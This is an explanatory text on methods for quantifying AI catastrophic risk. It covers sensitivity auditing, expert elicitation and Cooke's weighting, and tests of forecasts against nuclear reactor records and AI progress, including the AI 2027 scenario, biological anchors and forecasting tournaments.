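Sensitivity analysis takes the question as given, and it cannot show that the modeller chose a convenient one or set ranges to suit a client. *Sensitivity auditing* (Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2023) presents a checklist for these problems. Under its seven rules, an auditor should watch for mathematics used to impress, look for unstated assumptions, check whether anyone has understated or exaggerated the uncertainty, find the sensitive assumptions before critics do, insist on transparency, ask whether the model addresses the right problem, and carry out a proper uncertainty and sensitivity analysis.

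They apply the list to PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The organisers publish a standard error for each country's score. But in past rounds some countries exceeded the organisers' 5% limit on excluding potential participants, such as newly arrived immigrants or pupils with special needs. Weaker students may also stay away. These omissions could change a country's rank by more than the published error suggests. The objection about the right sums is that PISA treats education mainly as a route to economic growth, which more precise scores would not address.

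Motives can distort reported uncertainty in either direction. Somebody who wants a project approved has a reason to keep the range narrow, because a cost-benefit analysis that runs from a large loss to a large gain is unpersuasive, while somebody who wants to block a regulation has a reason to widen it. The White House memorandum that called the uncertainties in the social cost of carbon "too great" deserves to be audited for such distortion as much as any estimate it dismissed. The timing of a sensitivity analysis also matters. Lo Piano and colleagues mention that Nicholas Stern turned to sensitivity analysis after critics had contested his estimate of climate damage, and they consider his analysis weak.

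An auditor of an AI risk model would first ask who built it and what they stood to gain. A company assessing its own system benefits from low estimates and tight ranges, while a group campaigning for a pause may benefit from a long upper tail. The auditor would also ask who bears the harms the model omits. A model of cyberattacks that counts only financial losses gives little weight to a small hospital that has to turn patients away. Lo Piano and colleagues want affected people, journalists and whistleblowers to take part in the audit, because experts may share the modeller's blind spots.

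Audits have no set standard that a model must meet to pass, and auditors have their own motives. A hostile critic can always find another debatable choice in any model. A reasonable safeguard is to ask critics to change the assumption they object to, rerun the model and report how much the result changes.

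## Expert judgement as a model input

A sensitivity analysis can show which input matters most, but it doesn't provide that input's value. There are no records of how often criminals succeed with an AI system that doesn't exist yet, so modellers get numerical estimates from experts through a structured procedure called expert elicitation.

### Four numbers for every question

SaferAI's cyberattack models rely on the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Experts first study each question and answer it alone. They then discuss their answers and reasoning before answering again, and the organisers combine the second set of answers. Answering alone first makes it harder for one confident speaker to determine everyone's estimate, and the discussion can reveal that people have read a question differently.

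For every question, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their percentage confidence that the truth lies in that range. Letting experts choose the percentage should reduce overconfidence. Suppose two experts put an attack step's chance of success between 20% and 40%, but one is 90% sure of that range and the other only 60% sure. The modeller fits a wider distribution to the less confident answer.

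SaferAI gives every expert equal weight. If eight experts expect $100 million of damage a year and a ninth expects $2 billion, the average is $311 million, about three times what the other eight expect. The average is the same whether the ninth expert knows something the others have missed or is bad at estimating.

### Nine experts and one kind of attack

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They estimated uplift for a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. A typical question was how likely a criminal group was to complete some step if a given benchmark task was the hardest its AI system could reliably solve. Each expert had to make and explain 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of difficulty, in two rounds. Between the rounds they met online for a discussion led by superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in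 forecasting tournaments. The exercise cost about $10,000 and took eight weeks, even though SaferAI saved effort by leaving out any step that succeeded at least 85% of the time without AI.

Murray and colleagues had no true values to compare the experts' answers with, so they checked whether the experts were consistent. They measured the correlation between the width of each expert's ranges and the distance of that expert's best guesses from the group average, because someone whose estimate is far from everyone else's has a reason to be less sure of it. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts were hardly less confident when they disagreed with the group. Some answers also appeared to be mistakes. One expert gave a value with AI that was a third of the value without it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability.

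The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This may be partly because probabilities cannot exceed 100%. A step that succeeds 60% of the time can become at most two thirds more likely to succeed, while the number of attackers could grow a hundredfold. Closer agreement on probabilities therefore does not show that the experts knew more about them.

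### Weighting experts by their record

Roger Cooke's classical model, published in 1991, gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions, whose answers the organisers know and the experts don't. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the scoring. For each seed question, an expert names three values that the truth should fall below with probabilities of 5%, 50% and 95%. These values divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The gap between those shares and the expert's actual record is:

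T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

N is the number of seed questions, pₖ is the share of true answers that should fall in bin k, and sₖ is the share that did. The sign Σ means adding up the four bins. The calibration score, C, is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a gap at least this large through bad luck, and it comes from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. These are the scores for some possible records on 20 seed questions:

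| Truth below the 5% value | Between 5% and 50% | Between 50% and 95% | Above the 95% value | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.00014 |

An expert could be perfectly calibrated and still give ranges too wide to be useful, so Cooke also scores informativeness:

I = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ), averaged over the seed questions

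Here rₖ is the width of bin k as a share of the whole scale. The scale covers every expert's values and the true answer, plus a 10% margin at each end. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who names 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15, and one who names 20, 50 and 80 scores 0.23.

An expert's weight is proportional to C × I, or zero if C is below a cut-off. The organisers choose the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the highest score on the seed questions. Suppose the expert with wide ranges has the second record in the table and the expert with narrow ranges has the last. The first expert then counts almost 900 times as much as the second, because the first's calibration score is more than 4,000 times as high, while the second's informativeness score is only five times as high.

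The evidence that Cooke's weights beat a plain average is weaker than it looks. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes a comparison by Cooke and Goossens in which Cooke's weights outscored equal weights in 44 of 45 cases. But the score was calibration times informativeness, which the method is designed to maximise. A fairer test would set the weights on some seed questions and score the combined forecast on others. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites three studies in which equal weights did about as well as the alternatives or only slightly worse.

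Weighting probably helps most when a panel includes some very poor estimators. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applies Cooke's method to groups of language models. Equal averaging was competitive when every model was strong, but became fragile when the group included unreliable models. Weighting might also help a panel like SaferAI's, in which one person seems to have overlooked the baseline.

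Critics also object that the weights depend on which seed questions the organisers pick. Calleo adds that the calibration score assumes the questions are independent, and they often aren't. If all 20 seed questions are about AI test scores in the same year, and progress that year was unexpectedly fast, most of the true answers will be above every expert's median. Everyone will then look badly calibrated because of one surprise. In Calleo's simulations, up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts failed a test that only 5% should fail. In three published studies on conflict and economics, the 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

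One correction is to calculate the score as if there were fewer questions. Counting 20 questions as 12.5 raises the third score in the table from 0.10 to 0.28. Adding more questions on the same subject helps only up to a point, because if every pair has a correlation of at least 0.25, any number of them is equivalent to at most about 15 independent questions.

### From known answers to unprecedented events

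Cooke's method makes the most sense when the seed questions resemble the real ones. In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), the seed questions were about past changes in food prices and the real questions were about future ones. Britain had never left the European Union, but there was still reason to give weight to an expert who understood what moves food prices. For an AI catastrophe, the nearest seed questions are only about test results and small incidents.

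A study by the Forecasting Research Institute suggests that such questions may settle little. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the results of a laboratory trial. The trial tested whether AI helped 153 novices with tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Of the novices with internet access alone, 6.6% completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2% of those who also had AI models from mid-2025. The difference was not statistically significant.

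The median forecasts had been 12% without AI and 27% with it. Superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%, while virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. The groups were small, but the result suggests that the people who know a subject best don't necessarily estimate its probabilities best.

Parry and colleagues also asked the panel for the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The median was 0.3% for the whole panel and 0.18% for the 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately. The middle half of those 15 people's answers still ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, a factor of more than 70. Using only their answers would have lowered the estimate somewhat but left most of the disagreement.

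Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their outbreak forecast, 30 kept it and nine raised it. Their forecasts also converged, but some of the convergence may be conformity, because they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the results. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that collective forecasts on forecasting platforms generally match how often events occur, but are systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

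### Language models as estimators

Human panels cost $10,000 a scenario, so SaferAI could not afford them for all nine of its models and used language models for the rest. Murray and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the profiles of five invented cybersecurity experts. For each profile, the model had to work out what the benchmark task required, make an estimate, check it for overconfidence and give a final answer.

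In the ransomware scenario, the language model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The damage formula multiplies three quantities, so if a language model gives half the human figure for each, its total is an eighth of the human total, even if it matches every probability. The model's lower estimates could still be more accurate, because the human figures are not ground truth.

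The five profiles also agreed with one another more than the nine people did. The agreement may be genuine, or it may arise because all five profiles ran on one language model and so share its training and blind spots. The language model also gave some illogical answers, sometimes expecting less uplift from an AI system that could solve a harder task, although the instructions stated that such a system could solve all the easier ones too. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* reports that uplift estimates based on two different benchmarks were within 3.6 percentage points of each other. That shows the estimator is fairly consistent, but its estimates could still all be too low.

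Language models sometimes give higher estimates than people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard that takes the median forecast of four leading models. In September 2026 the median was a 6% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. The institute's expert panel had given 2% on a similar question. The four models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, so the choice of model mattered about as much as the choice between models and people.

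Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that AI systems now answer ordinary forecasting questions roughly as well as the best human forecasters. SaferAI's questions, however, are conditional. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Researchers at the institute expect gradual improvement and are preparing a new test.

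### The parts or the total

The modeller has to decide what to ask, whoever provides the estimates. A commenter on SaferAI's online post about its models argued that it would be better to describe an AI system to cybersecurity experts and ask them directly for the total yearly damage than to estimate each step. The experts can then allow for reactions by attackers, defenders and governments that the formula leaves out. The commenter thought that careful estimates of each step could not make up for leaving out considerations this large.

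SaferAI argued that narrow questions are easier to answer and more useful to defenders. People answering a broad question may each imagine a different scenario, so nobody can tell whether they disagree about the facts or about what the question means. A model made of parts also shows where two experts disagree.

SaferAI added that experts agree more easily on narrow questions. The critic considered this a bad reason to prefer such questions. Suppose two experts accept every number in a model that estimates $168 million of damage. One expects defenders to respond and would put the real total at $80 million. The other expects success to attract more criminals and would put it at $300 million. They appear to agree only because nobody asked them how defenders and criminals would react.

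Research on elicitation gives some support to SaferAI's practice of breaking questions into parts. A standard textbook cites three studies, published between 1988 and 1996, as evidence that this improves people's estimates. SaferAI acknowledges that these studies are old and may not apply to its models. It also doubts whether asking easier questions still helps once the answers are put through a simplified formula. Even if people generally estimate the parts better, those estimates cannot make up for a part the model omits.

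Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* offers a rough comparison. It combines historical cases with expert estimates to assess the risk of epidemics started by lone attackers. It concludes that if AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make viruses as complex as influenza, and also did well in a study of attack planning, the yearly chance of such an epidemic might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. Experts and forecasters who reviewed the report gave similar median estimates. This is mildly reassuring about the model, but the report they reviewed already contained an answer, which may have influenced theirs.

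Asking the same experts to estimate both the parts and the total would be more informative. If an expert's estimates for the parts multiply to $168 million but the same expert puts the total at $60 million, the organisers can ask why. The difference will come from either a mistake or a cause that should be added to the model. SaferAI would like to use direct estimates as a check but has lacked the time and money.

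### A condition that came true early

The largest study of expert opinion on AI and biological weapons asked for direct estimates. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters. They asked how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how the answer would change under various conditions. These are some of the experts' median answers:

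| Condition | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None stated | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row are demanding. Companies would have to keep the most advanced models closed and protect them against attempts to bypass their restrictions. Major economies would have to require sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders.

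The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025, three months before the study came out. AI had probably also met another of the conditions, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats.

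A single forecaster can consistently put the risk at 0.3% overall and 1.5% if the condition is met only if they think the condition has at most a 20% chance of being met, because 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%. Once it was met, that forecaster should have moved to about 1.5%. Yet when Parry and colleagues asked their own panel some months later, the median was again 0.3%, not 1.5%, for a slightly broader outcome. The two panels were different, however, and medians need not be consistent in the way one person's beliefs should be.

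One possible reason is that the original answers reflected more than the test result. Alexander points out that a conditional forecast does not isolate cause and effect. If voters turn to the opposition because the economy is already weak, an opposition victory will predict a weak economy without causing it. Similarly, experts who thought a top virology score was years away may have pictured a world where AI was far ahead of expectations in every respect, and given 1.5% as their estimate for that world.

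They may also have overestimated how much a written test reveals about practical skill. The laboratory trial supports this explanation, at least for novices using the AI models of mid-2025. Parry and colleagues therefore asked for forecasts conditional on the results of a repeat trial. If 25% of novices with AI completed the core tasks, against 5% without it, the median forecast of the chance of a major outbreak would rise to 0.7%. The panel expected the success rate with AI to be only 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030, but most of the earlier participants' forecasts about the virology test had been at least five years too late.

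## Tests against what can be observed

People can eventually check expert forecasts of test scores and laboratory trials against the results, which is an advantage over forecasts of catastrophe. But a model of catastrophe also has observable implications, such as how many years to expect without a catastrophe, how often smaller accidents should happen and how fast AI should improve before a catastrophe.

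### What quiet years rule out

If an event happens at random at a steady rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the silence:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = 3.0 / T

If an event has not occurred in n years, the 95% upper bound on its annual rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. Five years without an AI catastrophe give a bound of 3/5, or 0.6 a year, so that record is consistent with a rate as high as one catastrophe every 20 months.

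*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* treats biological weapons as an exception to the general lack of data, because the absence of attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk. But the bound is loose. Thirty years without an attack would set it at 10% a year. Righetti estimates that AI raises the risk of an epidemic started by a lone attacker from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, and it would take 500 years without one to rule out the higher figure.

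Aviation has the same difficulty on a larger scale. American rules require that failures which would prevent a safe landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours. To show this from flight records alone, a manufacturer would need three billion flight hours without such a failure, so it has to rely mostly on tests of the aircraft's parts.

The bound also assumes a constant rate. If the rate of AI catastrophes doubles every year, five years without one are compatible with a rate of about 1.5 in the fifth year and 3.1 in the sixth. The early years provide little evidence about the later rate because attackers had weaker AI then.

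The absence of a catastrophe from the record is even weaker evidence of a low rate when the catastrophe would leave no survivors. Anyone alive to check the record will find no such event, whether the yearly chance was 1% or 5%. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom named this effect the "anthropic shadow" in 2010. Philosophers disagree about whether being alive to check is itself evidence of a low rate, but counting the years without a catastrophe adds nothing to that argument.

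### Fifty years of a reactor study

Nuclear engineers had a similar problem in the early 1970s. American commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) without a core melting, which only showed that the rate was probably below 1 melt in 67 reactor-years. The US Atomic Energy Commission therefore paid for a calculation of the rate. Norman Rasmussen of MIT led the work, and the final report, WASH-1400, came out in October 1975.

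Rasmussen's team drew event trees and fault trees for two reactors and applied the results to a hundred. They estimated that a core would melt once in 20,000 reactor-years, with an upper bound of roughly once in 3,000, and that most melts would kill few people or none. The executive summary put the chance of 100 reactors causing an accident that killed at least 100 people at 1 in 100,000 a year, about the same as for meteorites.

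Critics attacked the numbers, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over as regulator, asked the physicist Harold Lewis to chair a review. In September 1978 his group reported that the trees were valuable and that regulators should use them more. But it could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, and it believed that their error bounds were "greatly understated". It blamed scarce data, poor statistics and the difficulty of allowing for failures with a common cause. The Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had already shown how serious such failures could be in March 1975, when a worker using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to cables and disabled several safety systems at once.

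In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable. It did not abandon the method, and its staff could still use parts of the study with care.

Ten weeks later, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve had stuck open, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. WASH-1400 had ranked small leaks and human error among the most important causes of a melt, when regulators were concentrating on large pipe breaks. Its ranking of causes was therefore useful even though its overall risk estimate was in doubt.

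Later experience provides a rough test of the total. These are the numbers of melts to expect at the study's central estimate and at its upper bound, with approximate operating experience:

| Record | Reactor-years | Expected at 1 in 20,000 | Expected at 1 in 3,000 | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States to March 1979 | 400 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 1 |
| United States to date | 5,000 | 0.25 | 1.7 | 1 |
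| World to date | 20,000 | 1.0 | 6.7 | 3 accidents, 5 cores |

In 1979 the Three Mile Island accident looked like strong evidence against the central estimate, which gave it a chance of only 2%. American reactors have since run for more than four decades without another meltdown. Under the same estimate, the chance of at least one meltdown over the whole American record is 22%, so the accident is now unremarkable.

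The worldwide record points to a higher rate, but how strongly depends on whether one counts accidents or melted cores. If the expected number is 1, the chance of three or more accidents is 8%. The chance of five or more melted cores is 0.4% if each melts independently, but three of them melted at Fukushima after a single tsunami knocked out their cooling in 2011. Chernobyl, where a core was destroyed in 1986, was a Soviet design that the study never covered. After 20,000 reactor-years, the observations suggest that melts are more common worldwide than WASH-1400 estimated for American plants, but they still cannot settle whether the estimate was wrong for those plants. Any model of AI catastrophe will have to be tested against far less experience.

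### Near misses

In September 1977, before the Three Mile Island accident, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and they noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes. Engineers at the manufacturer wrote memos about the danger, but the operators at Three Mile Island never received the warning.

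In 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began to use near misses as data. For each one, its analysts take the equipment failures that occurred as given and calculate the probability that the remaining equipment would have failed too. They then add up these probabilities and divide by the number of reactor-years. Suppose 400 reactor-years contain no meltdowns, but include one event that had a 1 in 10 chance of ending in a meltdown and four that each had a 1 in 100 chance. The probabilities add up to 0.14, which gives an estimated rate of about 1 in 2,900 per reactor-year. The rule of three would give only an upper bound of 1 in 133.

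The first results, published in 1982, covered 1969 to 1979 and gave a severe core damage rate of between 1.7 and 4.5 per thousand reactor-years. That was at least 30 times the central estimate in WASH-1400. Industry analysts thought the rate was far too high. A few events, including Browns Ferry and Three Mile Island, accounted for most of it.

The dispute was possible because turning a near miss into a number requires a model. Someone has to estimate how likely the remaining barriers were to fail, using the same kind of event tree the data are supposed to test. This would be harder for AI than for reactors, because an analyst can test a spare pump a thousand times but has little basis for estimating how often an AI developer's last safeguard would have stopped an attack that got past the others. Near misses could still show which routes to harm are real, as Davis-Besse did.

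### Grading *AI 2027*

Timeline models make predictions that can be checked much sooner. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025 by comparing actual progress on each measure with predicted progress. *AI 2027* predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

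Overall, they put progress in 2025 at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, a figure that combines categories of prediction. Averaging the individual predictions instead gave 75%, and their median was 84%. Time horizons grew at 104% of the pace in a central run of the original model, but at only 66% of the pace in the mistaken graph that the team had published. In August 2026, with more data, Lifland and colleagues raised the overall estimate to between 70% and 90%.

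This is a good record for such a specific scenario, and the grading is also useful for forecasting. If progress continues at 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of falling within 2027.

The speed-up that AI gives to software research is the measure closest to the scenario's central claim, but it is also the hardest to grade because nobody can measure it directly. In February it was behind the scenario's schedule, mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025. In November, Lifland and colleagues used METR's assessment of Anthropic to calculate that it was five months ahead. AI research did speed up during those months, but both results depended heavily on someone's estimate of the speed-up.

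The predictions graded so far also come from the beginning of the scenario. As with World3, futures that end very differently can start the same way. Test scores and revenue in 2026 may be the same whether companies later keep control of superhuman AI or lose it.

### What went wrong with biological anchors

The AI timeline model with the longest track record comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", which put the arrival of transformative AI at around 2050. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, using several biological comparisons that ranged from the computation in a human brain to that of all the animals that ever evolved. For each estimate, she worked out when developers could afford that much computation, then averaged the results.

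Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the inputs to Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors forecast with what happened. She was roughly right about how fast spending would grow and chip prices would fall. Her large error was in algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed. She expected a gain of about 30% a year, and the actual gain was about 200%. Together with smaller errors in the same direction, this meant that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she had forecast.

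The distance to cover was about twelve orders of magnitude, or a trillionfold. The time needed is 12 divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth:

12 / log₁₀(3.6) = 21.6 years

12 / log₁₀(10.7) = 11.7 years

Starting from 2020, the first gives a date in the early 2040s and the second gives one in the early 2030s. When an analyst put the newer figures into Tom Davidson's extended version of the model, the date moved from 2043 to 2030.

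Cotra took her rate mainly from one paper about image recognition. Across its six data points, the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months, a gain of nearly 70% a year. She lowered the figure because she expected slower progress on harder problems. Later research found that progress is often faster on hard problems, where the easy improvements are not yet used up. She had written that this was the part of the model she had spent the least time on.

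A global sensitivity analysis might have found the weak point in Cotra's model in 2020. Readers could change the inputs, but the model used single values instead of ranges for important growth rates. The model assigned a probability below 10% to dates as early as those many forecasters now expect.

*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* disputes that one bad input was to blame. Multiplying rough guesses works if each is off by a factor of about two, because the errors partly cancel, and five such guesses typically give a total error of less than a factor of five. It fails if a guess has no connection with the subject. For example, more than 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor came from nematode worms, which has no bearing on how hard AI is to build. Astral Codex Ten had already argued that the extreme anchors cancel out and that using only the most plausible one barely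 changes the date. The critique's objection is that a process that produces one meaningless anchor gives little reason to trust the others.

Because Cotra's model had separate parts, critics could find the largest error and measure its effect, which nobody could do with a bare guess of 2050. But the corrected date of 2030 is still untested. It agrees with what many forecasters now believe, and no one yet knows whether they are right. Someone who corrects a model after the fact also knows which answer would look good, and that may influence the correction.

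### Tournaments and surveys

A forecasting record is harder to attribute to one person's luck when it covers many forecasters. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), participants made predictions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. They included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

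The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress. On average, superforecasters had given a probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred on four AI tests, and experts 24.6%. The biggest surprise was AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, to which superforecasters had given 2.3% and experts 8.6%. The forecasters also expected cheaper green hydrogen and far more carbon capture than there turned out to be, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

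Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individuals did no better than two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was clearly more accurate than the typical individual, but no more accurate than the trend rule.

Epoch AI scored a different group, 421 people who forecast 2025 in a survey by the AI Digest. Most had worked or studied in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. These are some of their median forecasts for the end of the year:

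| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing software | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking puzzles | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

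They did well on most of the tests but worse on events outside them. Their error on Cybench matters for risk models because SaferAI used a top score of 55% to represent the best systems of autumn 2025, and that input was out of date by the end of December.

The forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of biological and chemical risk from medium to high, which it did. Such a rating is a company's judgement of what its model could do, so it is weaker evidence than an observed harm.

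Later panels also underestimated the pace of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected AI to score 14% on a competitive programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares the forecasts of several groups over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. He had given this a 7% chance of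 happening by the end of 2027. He had also expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% in September.

Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would not yet have large effects on output or employment. Unexpectedly fast progress makes anyone who always predicts fast progress look accurate. The company leaders' good record is evidence of their judgement only if they would have predicted a slowdown had one been coming.

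### Whose estimate of the long-run risk?

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between participants' accuracy on the tournament's near-term questions and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. The organisers had hoped that this accuracy would show whose long-run estimates to trust, but so far it has not.

One reason is that accuracy hardly varied. The best and worst groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, so there was little difference in skill that beliefs about extinction could correlate with. Many of the questions also concerned rare events that did not happen, and almost everyone gets those right.

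A narrower comparison is less informative than it first appears. The median expert in the tournament put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The experts had also been less surprised by AI progress. If the four AI tests were independent, multiplying the probabilities would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four results came about largely because AI in general improved faster than people expected. Treating them as a single surprise, and using the average probabilities, lowers the ratio to 2.5 to 1.

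Even that advantage concerns the speed of AI progress, which is only one part of the risk. A forecaster's estimate of the risk can be written as:

P(catastrophe) = P(very advanced AI by 2100) × P(catastrophe, if it arrives)

Someone who underestimated progress should raise the first factor, the probability of very advanced AI, but raising it from 0.7 to its maximum of 1 increases the product by only 43%. In an earlier exercise, the institute brought together 22 people in two groups. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The first estimate is more than 160 times the second, and most of that difference must come from the second factor unless the sceptics thought very advanced AI extremely unlikely. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds,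 and they expected the answer to one of the best questions to close about 5% of the gap.

In Epoch AI's results, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted AI progress in 2025 about as well as people who expected them later. Two forecasters can agree on next year's test scores and disagree about what high scores mean for the world. Cotra ranked third of the 421 forecasters, although the date Cotra gave in 2020 now looks decades too late. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (November 2026) wrote that if the current acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

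A good record on near-term forecasts is a reason to use a forecaster's estimates of the pace of AI, but almost no reason to prefer their estimate of how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe.

### Testing one input

Experiments can test some of a risk model's inputs directly, even when its final output can't be tested. The best example is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026), a laboratory trial with 153 novices. Parry and colleagues asked their panel to predict the trial's results.

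On the core tasks, about four people succeeded with AI (5.2%) and about five without it (6.6%). With numbers this small, the data are compatible with any true effect from a decrease of about 10 percentage points to an increase of about 7. The trial is therefore evidence against the panel's median forecast of a 15-point increase and against the 10-point increase in Righetti's scenario, at least for these tasks and models. It cannot rule out a 5-point increase, which would nearly double the success rate.

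The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, which suggests some benefit. For example, 69% succeeded at growing cells with AI, compared with 55% without it, though this difference too could be due to chance. A risk model that uses only the rate of completing all five tasks would leave out an improvement on individual tasks, while one that multiplies the success rates for each task would include it.

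The trial took place in the summer of 2025, and the models it tested are now well out of date. An experiment measures uplift for particular AI systems and people, but risk modelers need estimates for next year's systems and for attackers who may have more training or patience. Repeating the trial would show how uplift changes as AI improves, which is more useful than one precise result.

Who takes part can also bias a trial. METR's study of programmers found that AI made them between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues report that METR thinks these figures are too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. In a survey, Anthropic's staff gave an average estimate of 4 times as fast. Staff may exaggerate, but they also use stronger models, so the true speedup at a leading company could be well above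 METR's figures and well below 4.

### Predictions made in advance

*A Methodology* reports that SaferAI's developers have so far checked their cyberattack models mostly by comparing one method of estimation with another, which cannot show whether both are wrong. They propose to preregister predictions (publish them before the results exist) about how much AI will help people in future cybersecurity trials. They expect the trial results to be the least noisy ground truth available to them.

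Their second proposal uses threat data, the records that security companies keep of real attacks. One of their models predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each criminal group will carry out many more double-extortion attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and also threaten to publish them. The developers think security companies would be able to see an increase that large. If a model predicted ten times more damage and the yearly figures did not change, the developers would count that as significant evidence against it.

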